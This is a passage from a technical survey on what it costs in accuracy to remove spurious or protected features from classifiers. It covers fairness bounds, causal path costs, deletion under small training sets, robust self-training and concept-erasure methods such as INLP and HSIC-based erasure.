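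A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the dependence matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues let the generator apply a different standard for each attribute to men and to women. This cut the difference in false negative rates from 21.4 to 17.2 points for gender-dependent attributes, with no loss of average precision, but had little effect for the others. Knowing that a label depends on S therefore helped them choose a better method, even though it had not predicted how much accuracy the first one would lose.

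Six of the attributes also appear in Li and colleagues' list of base rates, so we can roughly check whether the difference in base rates predicts the results.

| Attribute | Men | Women | Difference in base rates | Average precision lost | Narrowing of false negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose | 42% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.7 | 11.0 |
| Wavy hair | 14% | 45% | 0.31 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| Bags under eyes | 35% | 10% | 0.25 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
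| High cheekbones | 31% | 56% | 0.25 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Blond hair | 2% | 24% | 0.22 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pointy nose | 16% | 36% | 0.20 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The fairness gains tended to be larger where base rates differed more, but the accuracy losses showed no such pattern. Six attributes are too few to be sure of either result, especially since two of them, big nose and wavy hair, were labelled inconsistently.

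Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that skew, the share of positive images that come from the more common gender, helped predict which method would work better. Below a skew of 0.7, their generated images left a gap in false negative rates of 6.0 points, compared with 7.0 for a method that trains a separate classifier for each gender. At higher skew, the gap was 23.9 points with the generated images and 14.9 with separate classifiers. With gender as S, the gap narrowed by 3.2 points for attributes that were harder to learn than gender and by 0.8 points for easier ones, which is consistent with Nam and colleagues' account of malignant bias.

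*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) varied the training data more systematically and compared eight debiasing methods. In one task, classifiers judged whether a tweet was happy or sad, and S was the writer's dialect, Standard or African American English. The share of happy tweets in African American English ranged from 20% to 80% in training, while the test set stayed balanced. The ordinary classifier's accuracy and fairness changed greatly with this share, but those of seven of the eight debiasing methods changed little. Marginal dependence thus predicted how much an ordinary classifier's accuracy and fairness would decline, and so how much debiasing could improve them.

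It was less useful for choosing between methods. When Han and colleagues removed the link between dialect and label and varied only the proportion of happy tweets, most methods' accuracy changed considerably. The two exceptions both corrected for unequal classes as well as unequal groups. In a second task, predicting 28 occupations from biographies with gender as S, the test set kept its natural mix. Balancing the training data improved fairness but did not raise overall accuracy, and discarding cases to balance it lowered accuracy because too little data remained.

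A third task was to predict how positive a Facebook post was. Removing the author's gender from R with a linear method raised the correlation between predicted and true scores from 0.63 to 0.70. Han and colleagues suggest that the linear method suited the small dataset, where deeper methods seemed to overfit. The gain may therefore have come from limiting what the network could learn, which Jones and colleagues allow as an exception to their futility result.

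In the broadest test so far, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) applied seven debiasing methods to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from 44 tabular datasets, and trained 5,440 models. It then predicted each method's effect from properties of the dataset alone, which explained a substantial part of the variation.

How well the other features predicted the protected attribute, S, was the one property that mattered for predicting the change in fairness under all seven methods. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods and negligible for others. For adversarial debiasing, which makes a second network fail to predict S, structural details such as the proportion of yes-or-no columns mattered more than how predictable S was. No method was consistently best, and many interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01. A developer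 could use a model that predicts these changes to shortlist methods, but it depends on properties that neither bound includes.

Other recent results show that the strength of the correlation isn't enough to estimate the cost of removal. *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025) varied how strongly neckties were correlated with smiling in CelebA. As the correlation grew, all the methods became less fair, but only some lost accuracy. In the simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy slightly when historical bias affected one feature and considerably when it affected another.

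How much accuracy drops can depend more on the debiasing method than on anything in the data. *BiasEdit* reports a comparison on photographs in which smiling was correlated with being female and young. An ordinary network scored 96.6% on data like the training set and 46.9% on its worst group. Nam and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy to 51.1% but lowered accuracy on data like the training set to 62.2%. SoftConn raised worst-group accuracy to 51.8% and kept the other figure at 96.9%. Both methods used the same dataset, so its statistics alone could not have predicted the 34-point drop under Nam and colleagues' method.

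### Splitting the cost by causal path

A single figure for the cost of removal also doesn't show how much each part of the link between S and the label contributes to that cost. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, divide the cost among three causal paths. The direct path runs straight from S to the outcome, as when an employer pays women less for the same work. The indirect path runs through things that S influences, such as education or type of job. The third path runs through factors that are correlated with S but not caused by it, such as age. They call this third path spurious, a narrower use of the word than in machine learning.

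For each path, they build the best predictor in which S has no effect along that path and its usual effect along the others. The increase in error is the cost of removing the path. They divide the reduction in the difference between groups by this cost to get the fairness gained per unit of accuracy lost.

A small example shows how this works. Let S be 0 or 1, equally often, and let M be something that S influences:

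M = S + noise

Y = 2S + M + noise

The noise in M has a variance of 1. The table gives the increase in mean squared error when a predictor drops each effect, and the remaining difference between the groups' average predictions. The figures come from Plečko and Bareinboim's linear example, with a constant added to the predictor and a slip in their algebra corrected.

| Effects removed | Added squared error | Remaining difference |
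|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Direct | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect | 1.25 | 2 |
| Both | 3.25 | 0 |

The error added by removing a path depends on the order of removal. Removing the direct effect first adds 1 unit of error, and removing it second adds 2, because the two effects point the same way and their errors compound. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all orders, which gives 1.5 units for the direct effect and 1.75 for the indirect effect. The direct effect accounts for 2 of the 3 points of difference, so removing it closes 1.33 points per unit of error, compared with 0.57 for the indirect effect.

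Removing the direct effect differs from deleting S and retraining. Deleting S would give M a weight of 1.4 instead of 1, because M is a partial proxy for S. This would add only 0.8 to the error but leave a difference of 1.4 between the groups. Plečko and Bareinboim's predictor has to keep M's weight at 1, so its error increases slightly more, but it removes more of the difference.

Satisfying their definition can also reduce accuracy more than erasure does. Removing the indirect effect here means dropping M, including the variation in M unrelated to S. A predictor that used M − S would keep that variation and remove the whole difference with a loss of 2.25 instead of 3.25. The definition rules out such a predictor because it uses S directly to cancel S's effect through M.

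On real data, removing the indirect effect hurt performance the most. In US census records from 2018, with salary as the outcome and sex as S, removing the direct effect gave the best tradeoff, since it closed much of the gap in predicted salaries with only a small increase in error. In the COMPAS records, with race as S, the direct effect was negligible. Removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC by about 12 points and reduced the difference between groups by 5 points, while removing the third path lowered AUROC by 6 points and reduced the difference by 3. In a credit dataset with sex as S, only the indirect effect mattered, and removing it lowered AUROC by about 5 points and reduced the difference between groups by 1.5.

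These estimates require a causal diagram and the assumption that no unrecorded factor influences any two variables in it, such as S and the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They measured both on one distribution and took the recorded outcomes as correct. Under those conditions, a predictor with a fairness constraint can't be more accurate than the best predictor without one.

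### A procedure for estimating the cost

A developer can work from the cheapest calculation to the most expensive and stop once an option is clearly unacceptable.

1. Count how often each label occurs in each group, using trustworthy labels and cases that resemble the deployment distribution. With two labels and two groups, multiply the difference in base rates by the smaller group's share. If the result exceeds the error rate that users can tolerate, rule out full erasure and strict demographic parity. A low result does not show that erasure will be cheap.

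2. With more labels or groups, calculate I(Y;S) as a share of H(Y) on the same cases. If the input nearly determines the label, this is roughly the smallest share of the information that full erasure can destroy. It does not convert directly into lost accuracy.

3. In the training data, calculate H(Y|S) and count the cases in the rarest combination of label and S. If either is close to zero, collect conflicting cases before comparing removal methods. There is no standard threshold, since breaking points on the same coloured digits differed sixfold between methods.

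4. For deletion, train one classifier with S and another without it, and compare them on cases that resemble deployment. The counts from the first two steps can't replace this comparison, because S and Y alone do not determine the effect of deletion.

5. If the objection is only to some of the ways S affects predictions, draw a causal diagram and estimate the cost of each path on the deployment distribution. Experts should agree on the diagram before anyone sees the costs, or the estimates may influence which paths they call unfair.

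6. Train the remaining candidates and compare their total errors and their errors in each group, weighting the test cases to match deployment. If the future agreement rate is uncertain, repeat the weighting for the lowest and highest plausible rates. A method that wins at both is a safe choice on accuracy, and if the winner changes, the developer needs better evidence about which rate to expect.

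## Why accuracy can fall even when the other features suffice

The bounds on erasure and the conditional dependence describe the best possible classifier, which has learned everything about the label that can be learned from its inputs. Real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples, and Khani and Liang proved that this alone can make the error rise when S is deleted. In their setting, S adds no information about the label beyond the core features, and deleting it leaves those features intact.

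The plain-language account from Stanford AI Lab separates this cause of lost accuracy from two better-known ones, because each has its own remedy. If the core features are too noisy to determine the label, as when an object is blurred and only its background is clear, the developer needs better measurements. If the removal method damages the core features, the developer needs a more precise method. If the training cases are too few or too alike, the developer needs more varied ones.

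### One training case, many rules

Suppose the task is to predict a number, Y, from two core features, C₁ and C₂. The true rule is Y = 2C₁ + 2C₂, and the suspect feature is S = C₁ + αC₂ for some fixed number α. C₁ and C₂ determine S, so S adds no information. The training data consist of a single case with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0, so S = 1 and Y = 2.

Without S, every rule that gives C₁ a weight of 2 fits this case, whatever weight it gives C₂. Gradient descent usually starts with weights at or near zero and changes each one in proportion to the value of its feature in the training cases. C₂ is zero in the only case, so its weight stays at zero and the model learns [2, 0], which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the rules that fit. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero always ends at this minimum-norm rule, and Khani and Liang use it as a stand-in for what large networks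 do.

When S is available, C₁ and S both equal 1 in the training case, so their weights grow together and stop at 1 each. The sum of squared weights is then 2, compared with 4 without S. The model predicts C₁ + S, which equals 2C₁ + αC₂. This is equivalent to using weights [2, α] on C₁ and C₂, even though C₂ never varied in training.

| α | Error in the weight on C₂, with S | Error without S | Effect of deleting S |
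|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | Lowers the error |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Raises the error |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Raises the error |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Lowers the error |

Deleting the spurious feature raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. The training case looks the same for every α, so a developer who has only that case cannot tell which row applies.

### The general condition

With more features and more cases, the training data cover some directions of variation and miss others. Khani and Liang assume there is no noise, so both models predict perfectly in the directions they have seen, and all their errors come from the rest. For a new case, let Yᵤ and Sᵤ be the contributions of the unseen directions to Y and S. The model without S treats Yᵤ as zero and is wrong by Yᵤ. The model with S gives it some weight w, and is wrong by Yᵤ − wSᵤ. If E stands for the average over test cases,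 deletion raises the mean squared error exactly when

w² E[Sᵤ²] < 2w E[SᵤYᵤ]

In words, the weight on S must have the same sign as the relationship between S and Y in the unseen directions, and be less than twice the weight that would fit those directions best. The weight comes from the seen directions alone:

w = β·Πθ / (1 + β·Πβ)

Here θ and β are the true weights of the core features in Y and in S, and Π keeps only the directions that the training cases cover. S therefore helps when its relationship to the label in those directions also holds, at least roughly, in the directions the training cases don't cover.

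Because the averages depend on the test cases, deletion can help one group and hurt another. Add a third core feature to the example, with θ = [2, 2, 2], β = [1, 2, −2] and the training case [1, 0, 0]. The model with S behaves as [2, 2, −2] and the one without it as [2, 0, 0]. In a group where only the second feature varies, the model with S is exactly right, so deletion hurts. In a group where only the third varies, deletion halves the error. (The paper's prose swaps these two groups, but its formula gives this result.)

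### Disjoint causes and balanced data

Deleting S can raise the error even when entirely different features determine S and the label. Khani and Liang prove this in their first corollary for problems with at least four core features and few enough training cases. For any θ and β that are not multiples of each other, there is a training set with two test sets such that deletion raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other.

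A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let Y = C₁ and S = C₂, with a third feature that affects neither, and let the only training case be [1, 1, 1]. Nothing in that case shows which feature produced the label, so training gives each feature the same weight, which is ⅓ without S and ¼ with it.

| Test case | Y | S | Prediction with S | Prediction without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, −2] | 1 | 1 | ¼ | 0 |
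| [1, −1, 0] | 1 | −1 | −¼ | 0 |

Deletion raises the error in the first case and lowers it in the second. But deletion never raises the error if the causes are disjoint and the core features all vary equally and independently in the test data. Disjoint causes mean that S and Y have no relationship overall, so a positive relationship in the seen directions implies a negative one in the unseen directions.

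The second corollary concerns balanced data, in which S and Y are unrelated. For almost any list of labels and values of S, Khani and Liang show how to choose core features for a training set and two test sets, all with exactly those labels and values, so that deleting S raises accuracy on one test set and lowers it on the other.

In the paper's example, Y = C₁ + C₃ and S = C₁ + C₂ − C₃ − C₄. The training cases are [1, 0, 0, 0], with label 1, and [0, 1, 0, 0], with label 0. Test set A below also comes from the paper, and test set B is constructed the same way. S equals 1 in all six cases, so it carries no information about the label.

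| Test set | Labels | Mean squared error with S | Mean squared error without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 and 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| B: [0, 0, 1, −2] and [−1, 1, 1, −2] | 1 and 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The agreement rate, the base rates and I(Y;S) are the same for A and B, so no statistic that uses only S and Y can predict how deleting S will affect accuracy. The corollaries don't show how often deletion hurts in practice, because both rely on test sets chosen to emphasize directions absent from the training data.

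These results are compatible with the bounds on erasure, which concern a different operation and hold for any amount of data. With unlimited varied data, both of Khani and Liang's models would learn the true rule, and deletion would not increase the error. In test set B the bound on erasure is zero, yet deletion more than doubles the error, because two training cases are too few to determine the rule.

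### Experiments with small training sets

Khani and Liang then tested classifiers on three datasets, with few labelled cases and 50 runs each. Double-MNIST puts two handwritten digits side by side. The label is the left-hand digit, and S is a separate input that gives the right-hand digit, which matches the left-hand one 90% of the time. The other two datasets are for the lipstick and toxic-comment tasks described earlier. The row for misleading values gives the accuracy when S takes the value that is worst for the model in each case.

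| | Double-MNIST | Lipstick (CelebA) | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy with S | 92.7% | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy with S, misleading values | 47.3% | 66.7% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy without S | 92.1% | 82.5% | 89.0% |

Deleting S lowered average accuracy by about a point or less, while misleading values of S lowered it by 15 to 45 points. A developer who expects someone to tamper with S should therefore delete it. In the linear theory, too, the model with S never does better than the model without it when S can take its worst value.

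Only Double-MNIST, which had the smallest loss at 0.6 points, comes close to the conditions of the theory. Both digits are visible in the image, so the entry for the right digit adds no information. Masking an identity term removes information from the comment, and a photograph may not show someone's earrings clearly, so some of the loss in those two tasks may come from insufficient core features.

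On Double-MNIST, as in the lipstick task, accuracy changed more within groups than on average. Removing the spurious feature lowered accuracy by 1.8 points when the digits matched and raised it by 10.7 points when they differed. At those rates, removing it would raise overall accuracy if fewer than about 86% of pairs matched.

Masking identity terms made the toxic-comment classifier treat the terms more alike. The share of toxic comments it caught differed by up to 70.1 points between terms before masking and 28.4 after, and the share of harmless comments it passed differed by up to 20.5 points before and 1.8 after. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones. As the second corollary would suggest, a term's ratio of toxic to harmless comments did not predict how much its accuracy changed. The change was small for "straight" and "young"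 and large for "male" and "Chinese".

### Why more data narrows the gap

Each training case that varies in a new way turns an unseen direction into a seen one, so the data leaves less of the two models undetermined. In the first example, adding a second training case, [0, 1], is enough to make both models behave as [2, 2]. Khani and Liang also found that the difference between the models on Double-MNIST shrank as they added training cases, whether the digits matched or differed.

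Developers can therefore diagnose a loss by training with and without S on a quarter, a half and all of their data, and testing each pair of models on the same cases. If the accuracy gap closes as the data grow, more data should help. If it levels off, the core features are probably insufficient, and more cases of the same kind won't make up for removing S.

A model can still use S after the gap has closed. With α = 2 and both training cases, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on C₁, 0 on C₂ and 1 on S. The predictions are perfect as long as S keeps its usual relationship to C, but changing S alone changes them.

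That result depends on S being an exact function of C. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied the more usual case in which S is correlated with C but also varies on its own, and the label again depends only on C. They measured reliance on S by combining S from one input with C from an unrelated input, such as a truck on a boat's background, and checking whether the output still followed the label of the input that supplied S. They proved that linear regression without a penalty on large weights does not rely on S, on average, when there are more cases than features.

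Developers often add such a penalty because it reduces error when data are limited. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty that minimises error on familiar data always produces some reliance on S. The penalty shrinks the weights on C, and the weight on S partly compensates. They also showed that a very wide network with fixed random first-layer weights behaves like penalised linear regression even with no explicit penalty. The implied penalty is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training cases, so it shrinks as the training set grows.

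In an experiment with photographs of boats and trucks, classifiers relied more on the backgrounds when these were easier to learn, and made fewer errors on data like the training set. The researchers never deleted the background, so the result supports Khani and Liang's explanation but doesn't show how much accuracy would fall without it.

### Deleting one of several spurious features

Real data usually contain more than one spurious feature, and deleting one can increase a model's reliance on another. Khani and Liang give an example with θ = [2, 2, 2], the training case [1, 0, 0], and two spurious features, S₁ = C₁ − 3C₂ and S₂ = C₁ − 3C₃. With both available, C₁, S₁ and S₂ each get a weight of ⅔. Removing S₂ raises the weights on C₁ and S₁ to 1 each. The implied weights on C₂ and C₃ should both be 2. The removal moves the weight on C₂ from −2 to −3, so predictions get worse for a group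 in which C₂ varies. It moves the weight on C₃ from −2 to 0, so predictions improve for a group in which C₃ varies.

The effect was small on real photographs. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick classifier that also used earrings, the loss from misleading earrings entries grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points. Accuracy for celebrities who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

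Deleting a spurious feature can also lower a group's accuracy when the other weights stay the same. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses a linear classifier in which the core feature and each spurious feature count as a vote for one of two labels, and the features are independent given the label. In one version, the size of a vote is the log-odds that the feature agrees with the label, so 95% agreement gives a vote of 2.9 and 90% gives 2.2.

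Suppose the core feature's vote is 3, the background's is 4 and a watermark's is 2. When only the background misleads, the total for the correct label is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. Removing the watermark lowers the total to −1, which makes the classifier wrong. In general, removing a feature that points to the correct label creates an error exactly when the total was positive but no larger than that feature's vote. Removing a spurious feature never makes the worst case worse, because when all the spurious features mislead, there is one fewer misleading vote.

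Alavi tested this on bird photographs in which the background agreed with the label 95% of the time and a watermark 90%. Alavi made one feature random during training, which in this model has the same effect as deleting it. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark disagreed with the label. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background disagreed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background random, 85.8% with the watermark random, and 98.2% with both random.

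Correcting for only one spurious feature can do more damage when the data contain others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of cars in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. Ordinary training lost about 11 points of accuracy when only the object was unusual. Group DRO lost 27 points when given labels for the background alone, and under 4 when given labels for both features. They describe the larger loss as greater reliance on the object, but Alavi's model shows that losing a helpful background could produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer can change only the object and check whether the predictions move more than they did before the correction.

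Even that test can fail when many features are redundant. Alavi found that in pictures of cats and dogs with eight spurious features, randomising one rarely flipped a prediction, because the others outweighed it. Counting flips identified nothing to remove in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the classifier's score identified all eight features. Developers should therefore compare scores as well as predictions where possible.

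### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang's remedy, robust self-training, aims to keep the accuracy that S provides without needing S as an input. It requires unlabelled cases, which are often cheap, and has three steps:

1. Train a model with S on the labelled cases.
2. Use that model to label the unlabelled cases, for which S is known.
3. Train a second model without S on both sets of cases.

In the first example, an unlabelled case [0, 1] has S = α, so the first model labels it α. The second model then has to fit both [1, 0] with label 2 and [0, 1] with label α, so it learns the weights [2, α]. Khani and Liang proved that in their linear setting, with more independent unlabelled cases than core features, the second model makes the same predictions as the first.

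Overall accuracy recovered from 92.1% to 92.7% on Double-MNIST, from 82.5% to 83.2% on the lipstick task, and from 89.0% to 89.6% on toxic comments. The first two tasks used 50,000 unlabelled cases each.

| Group | With S | S deleted | S deleted, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching digits | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Differing digits | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
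| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

On Double-MNIST, self-training brought back most of the first model's errors on differing digits, but in the lipstick task it kept nearly all the gains from deletion. This is probably because the right-hand digit is easy to read from the image, whereas a small network has trouble finding earrings in a photograph and so could not learn to reproduce how the first model used the earrings entry.

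The second model ignores the entry for S, but in theory it learns to reconstruct S from C. That is acceptable if S might be missing or corrupted after deployment. It does not resolve the objection that a protected attribute should not influence decisions at all, because training teaches the model to use proxies for it. Self-training also preserves bad guesses along with good ones. With α = 5, it would learn [2, 5], which is worse than the [2, 0] from deletion alone.

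### Large pretrained models

A pretrained model has learned from a great deal of data before it is trained on the task, so deleting a spurious feature might reduce its accuracy less. Alavi's experiments indirectly support this. A network pretrained on a large collection of photographs had already learned most of what it needed to classify the birds. Retraining only its last layer, with the background and watermark made random, raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In a network trained from scratch on data with four spurious features, retraining only the last layer in the same way gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining.

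For language models, the clearest results come from tests that reverse the link between S and the label. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and S was the user's stated opinion of it. In the other, they distinguished attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and S was gender. The researchers either removed S from the text or averaged the model's predictions over versions with each value of S. The fine-tuned models had learned from data in which S and the label were strongly linked. The table gives AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5.

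| Task | Text unchanged | S removed | Average over values of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned | 0.062 | 0.659 | 0.700 |
| Maths, not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.609 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.271 | 0.919 | 0.913 |
| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.792 |

The maths models mostly repeated the user's opinion, even without fine-tuning, so removing that opinion helped greatly. Gender had much less influence on the models' occupation predictions until fine-tuning taught them to use it. However, removal helps most when the link between the feature and the label is reversed, and these figures don't show how much accuracy would be lost if the link held.

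Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, come closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost by giving up S, though their method reduces reliance on S without deleting it. They split the changes that fine-tuning made to a language model's weights into components and discard the weakest ones. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this cut the accuracy gap associated with the spurious feature by up to a factor of five and lowered task accuracy by less than two points. The discarded components may also have held useful knowledge of the task, so giving up S may not account for the whole loss.

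None of these three studies fine-tunes a pretrained model on a few hundred cases, once with S and once without it, and compares the two models where the link still holds. That experiment would show how much of Khani and Liang's effect remains after pretraining, and a developer can run it on their own task with little compute.

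## Choosing a removal method and checking what else it removes

A developer who removes S also has to decide how thoroughly to remove it. A cow classifier that needs to work on sand only has to stop using the ground. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes a more demanding case, in which a company shares text representations with its customers and wants to hide the writers' gender. The company then has to prevent anyone from recovering S from R by any means, which usually destroys more of the useful information.

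### Five ways to remove a feature

The table lists the main methods, starting with those that remove the least.

| Method | What it guarantees | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or masking | Changing the entry for S alone cannot change a prediction | Lost information where C is insufficient, and larger errors after training on few cases |
| Balancing or reweighting | S alone does not predict the label in the training data | Fewer cases, or unnatural ones |
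| Linear projection | No linear rule can recover S, if the projection is complete | Loss of core features that point in the same direction as S |
| Adversarial training | Only that one particular probe fails to recover S | Unstable training, with S partly left in and C partly lost |
| Nonlinear erasure | R is independent of S, if the method reaches its goal | Loss of everything in C that helps predict S |

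Deletion has a narrow guarantee because a classifier can still reconstruct S from whatever correlates with it, and robust self-training even teaches it to.

A developer can balance the data by discarding common cases, giving rare ones more weight or creating new ones. New text examples usually come from counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "She is a nurse" also appears as "He is a nurse". *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) points out that mechanical swapping also produces sentences such as "He gets pregnant", and so removes true information along with stereotypes. A classifier trained on balanced data can still use S in combination with C, as in the artificial task with the symbol 2.

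Linear projection changes the representation R. In iterative null-space projection (INLP), the developer trains a linear probe to predict S from R, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no new probe succeeds. Another method, LEACE, needs no trained probe and instead calculates a linear change that gives every group the same average representation. Linear predictors of S fail exactly when these averages are equal. Nonlinear predictors may still succeed, as they did on Kim and colleagues' chest X-rays.

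Adversarial training, which Jones and colleagues used on medical images, trains the network both to predict the label and to make a probe fail at detecting S. A different probe, trained afterwards, may still detect S.

Nonlinear methods try to remove every kind of dependence, and many measure it with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC considers all smooth functions of R and of S and adds up how strongly they vary together. With a suitable set of functions, it is zero only if R and S are independent. For n cases, the estimate is

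HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

Here K lists how similar each pair of cases is in R, L does the same for S, and H subtracts the averages.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, repeats two steps. It first trains a small network to lower the HSIC between R and S while keeping R related to the original representation and to any available task labels. It then re-expresses the result along the directions that carry most of the information to be kept and have no measurable link to S. When Akbari and colleagues tried using a single network for the whole job, removal stalled before S was gone.

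Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, then rebuilds it. Their decoder receives the true value of S along with R, so it can rebuild the input without S being stored in R, and an HSIC penalty reduces how much R encodes S. Reconstruction makes R keep everything else, whether or not it is needed for a given task.

### Independence overall and within each class

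Most adversarial and nonlinear methods try to make R independent of S across the whole dataset. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue that this is too strict when the link between S and the label exists only in the training data. They propose making R independent of S only among cases with the same label. One of their examples is a driver-assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning from photographs. Because driving on flooded roads is dangerous, the photographs of flooded roads come from a special facility, so the background correlates with the label.

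They prove for linear data that the ideal classifier passes this weaker test but fails the stricter one. Its prediction equals the label, so within a class it is constant and can't vary with S. Across classes, the prediction varies with S exactly as much as the label does.

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, with 60 sick people in A and 20 in B, and the core features always show who is sick. The table compares five rules for flagging people.

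| Rule | Sick people flagged, A and B | Healthy people flagged, A and B | Errors among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the sick | 60 of 60, 20 of 20 | 0 of 40, 0 of 80 | 0 |
| Flag everyone in A | 60 of 60, 0 of 20 | 40 of 40, 0 of 80 | 60 |
| Flag 20 in each group | 20 of 60, 20 of 20 | 0 of 40, 0 of 80 | 40 |
| Flag 40 in each group | 40 of 60, 20 of 20 | 0 of 40, 20 of 80 | 40 |
| Flag 60 in each group | 60 of 60, 20 of 20 | 0 of 40, 40 of 80 | 40 |

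Flagging the sick satisfies independence within each class because it treats sick people the same in both groups, and healthy people the same in both groups. It fails overall independence because it flags three times as many people in A. The three rules that flag equal numbers satisfy overall independence, and each makes 40 errors, the minimum under Zhao and Gordon's bound. Flagging everyone in A fails both tests, so the weaker, within-class test still detects a classifier that uses only the group.

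Requiring independence within each class lowers accuracy when C is insufficient. In the running example, the classifier can no longer fall back on S, so its accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. Under overall independence, its accuracy would be at most 60%.

The weaker condition also leaves R informative about S. Someone who saw only the perfect rule's flags could guess a person's group correctly 70% of the time, so the condition is unsuitable for hiding S. It is also only as reliable as the labels. If doctors missed half the cases in one group, a classifier that reproduces their diagnoses would still satisfy the condition. Reimers and colleagues add that their argument does not apply when S affects the label. For example, sex is relevant to predicting absence from work because of pregnancy.

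The idea was tested on small images of crosses and squares. In the training images every cross was green and every square violet, while the test images had random colours. An ordinary network identified the shape in 81.9% of cases. Four existing methods that aim at overall independence scored 73.6% to 77.1%, and three versions of the new method scored 84.0% to 85.4%. With the same HSIC penalty, changing only the condition from overall independence to independence within classes raised accuracy from 74.4% to 84.6%.

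The gain over the ordinary network is less convincing than the gain over the other methods. When every cross is green, a network that sorts by colour also responds almost identically to every image in a class, so the penalty can act only through small random variations in shade. Reimers and colleagues also chose the settings using unbiased validation images, which a developer may not have. On photographs of cats and dogs, with fur colour as S, the HSIC version of their method beat the same penalty for overall independence in all ten biased training sets, by 0.4 to 4.2 points. It beat the ordinary network by at most 1.8 points and did worse in two sets. Its main advantage there was avoiding the harm done by requiring overall independence.

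### How a probe can destroy the core features

INLP and adversarial training both locate S with a probe. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe may also use core features, even when S's own features are enough to predict S perfectly. When it does, the method removes those core features too.

Suppose, for example, that R consists of two numbers. The sign of the first gives the label, the sign of the second gives S, and the two signs match in 90% of cases.

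| Case | Share | R before projection | R after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label +, S + | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Label −, S − | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Label −, S + | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Label +, S − | 5% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe could predict S perfectly from the second number alone, with the closest cases 1 away from its boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also predicts S perfectly, but its closest cases are 1.41 away. Standard training tends towards the widest margin, so it finds the probe that adds the numbers.

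Projection then subtracts the average of the two numbers from both. This moves all the matching cases to (0, 0), where their labels can no longer be recovered. A classifier that used only the first number, and so never used S, falls from 100% accuracy to 55%. S can still be read perfectly from the conflicting cases. Another round of projection would remove S from those cases too, and leave every case at (0, 0).

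Adversarial training can leave S in R without the probe detecting it. The probe can have the same accuracy on two versions of R, only one of which contains S, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each case falls. If including some of S widens the margin for the main task, training pushes R toward the version that contains it.

The proofs assume that R stores C and S separately and that the network producing R stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues dropped these assumptions in experiments with RoBERTa. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as S. The other two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as S. They first trained classifiers on cases that all had the same value of S, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. A good method should have left these classifiers unchanged. On the contradiction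 task, INLP reduced accuracy to chance at every agreement rate above 50%. On the tweet tasks, accuracy ended below 60%.

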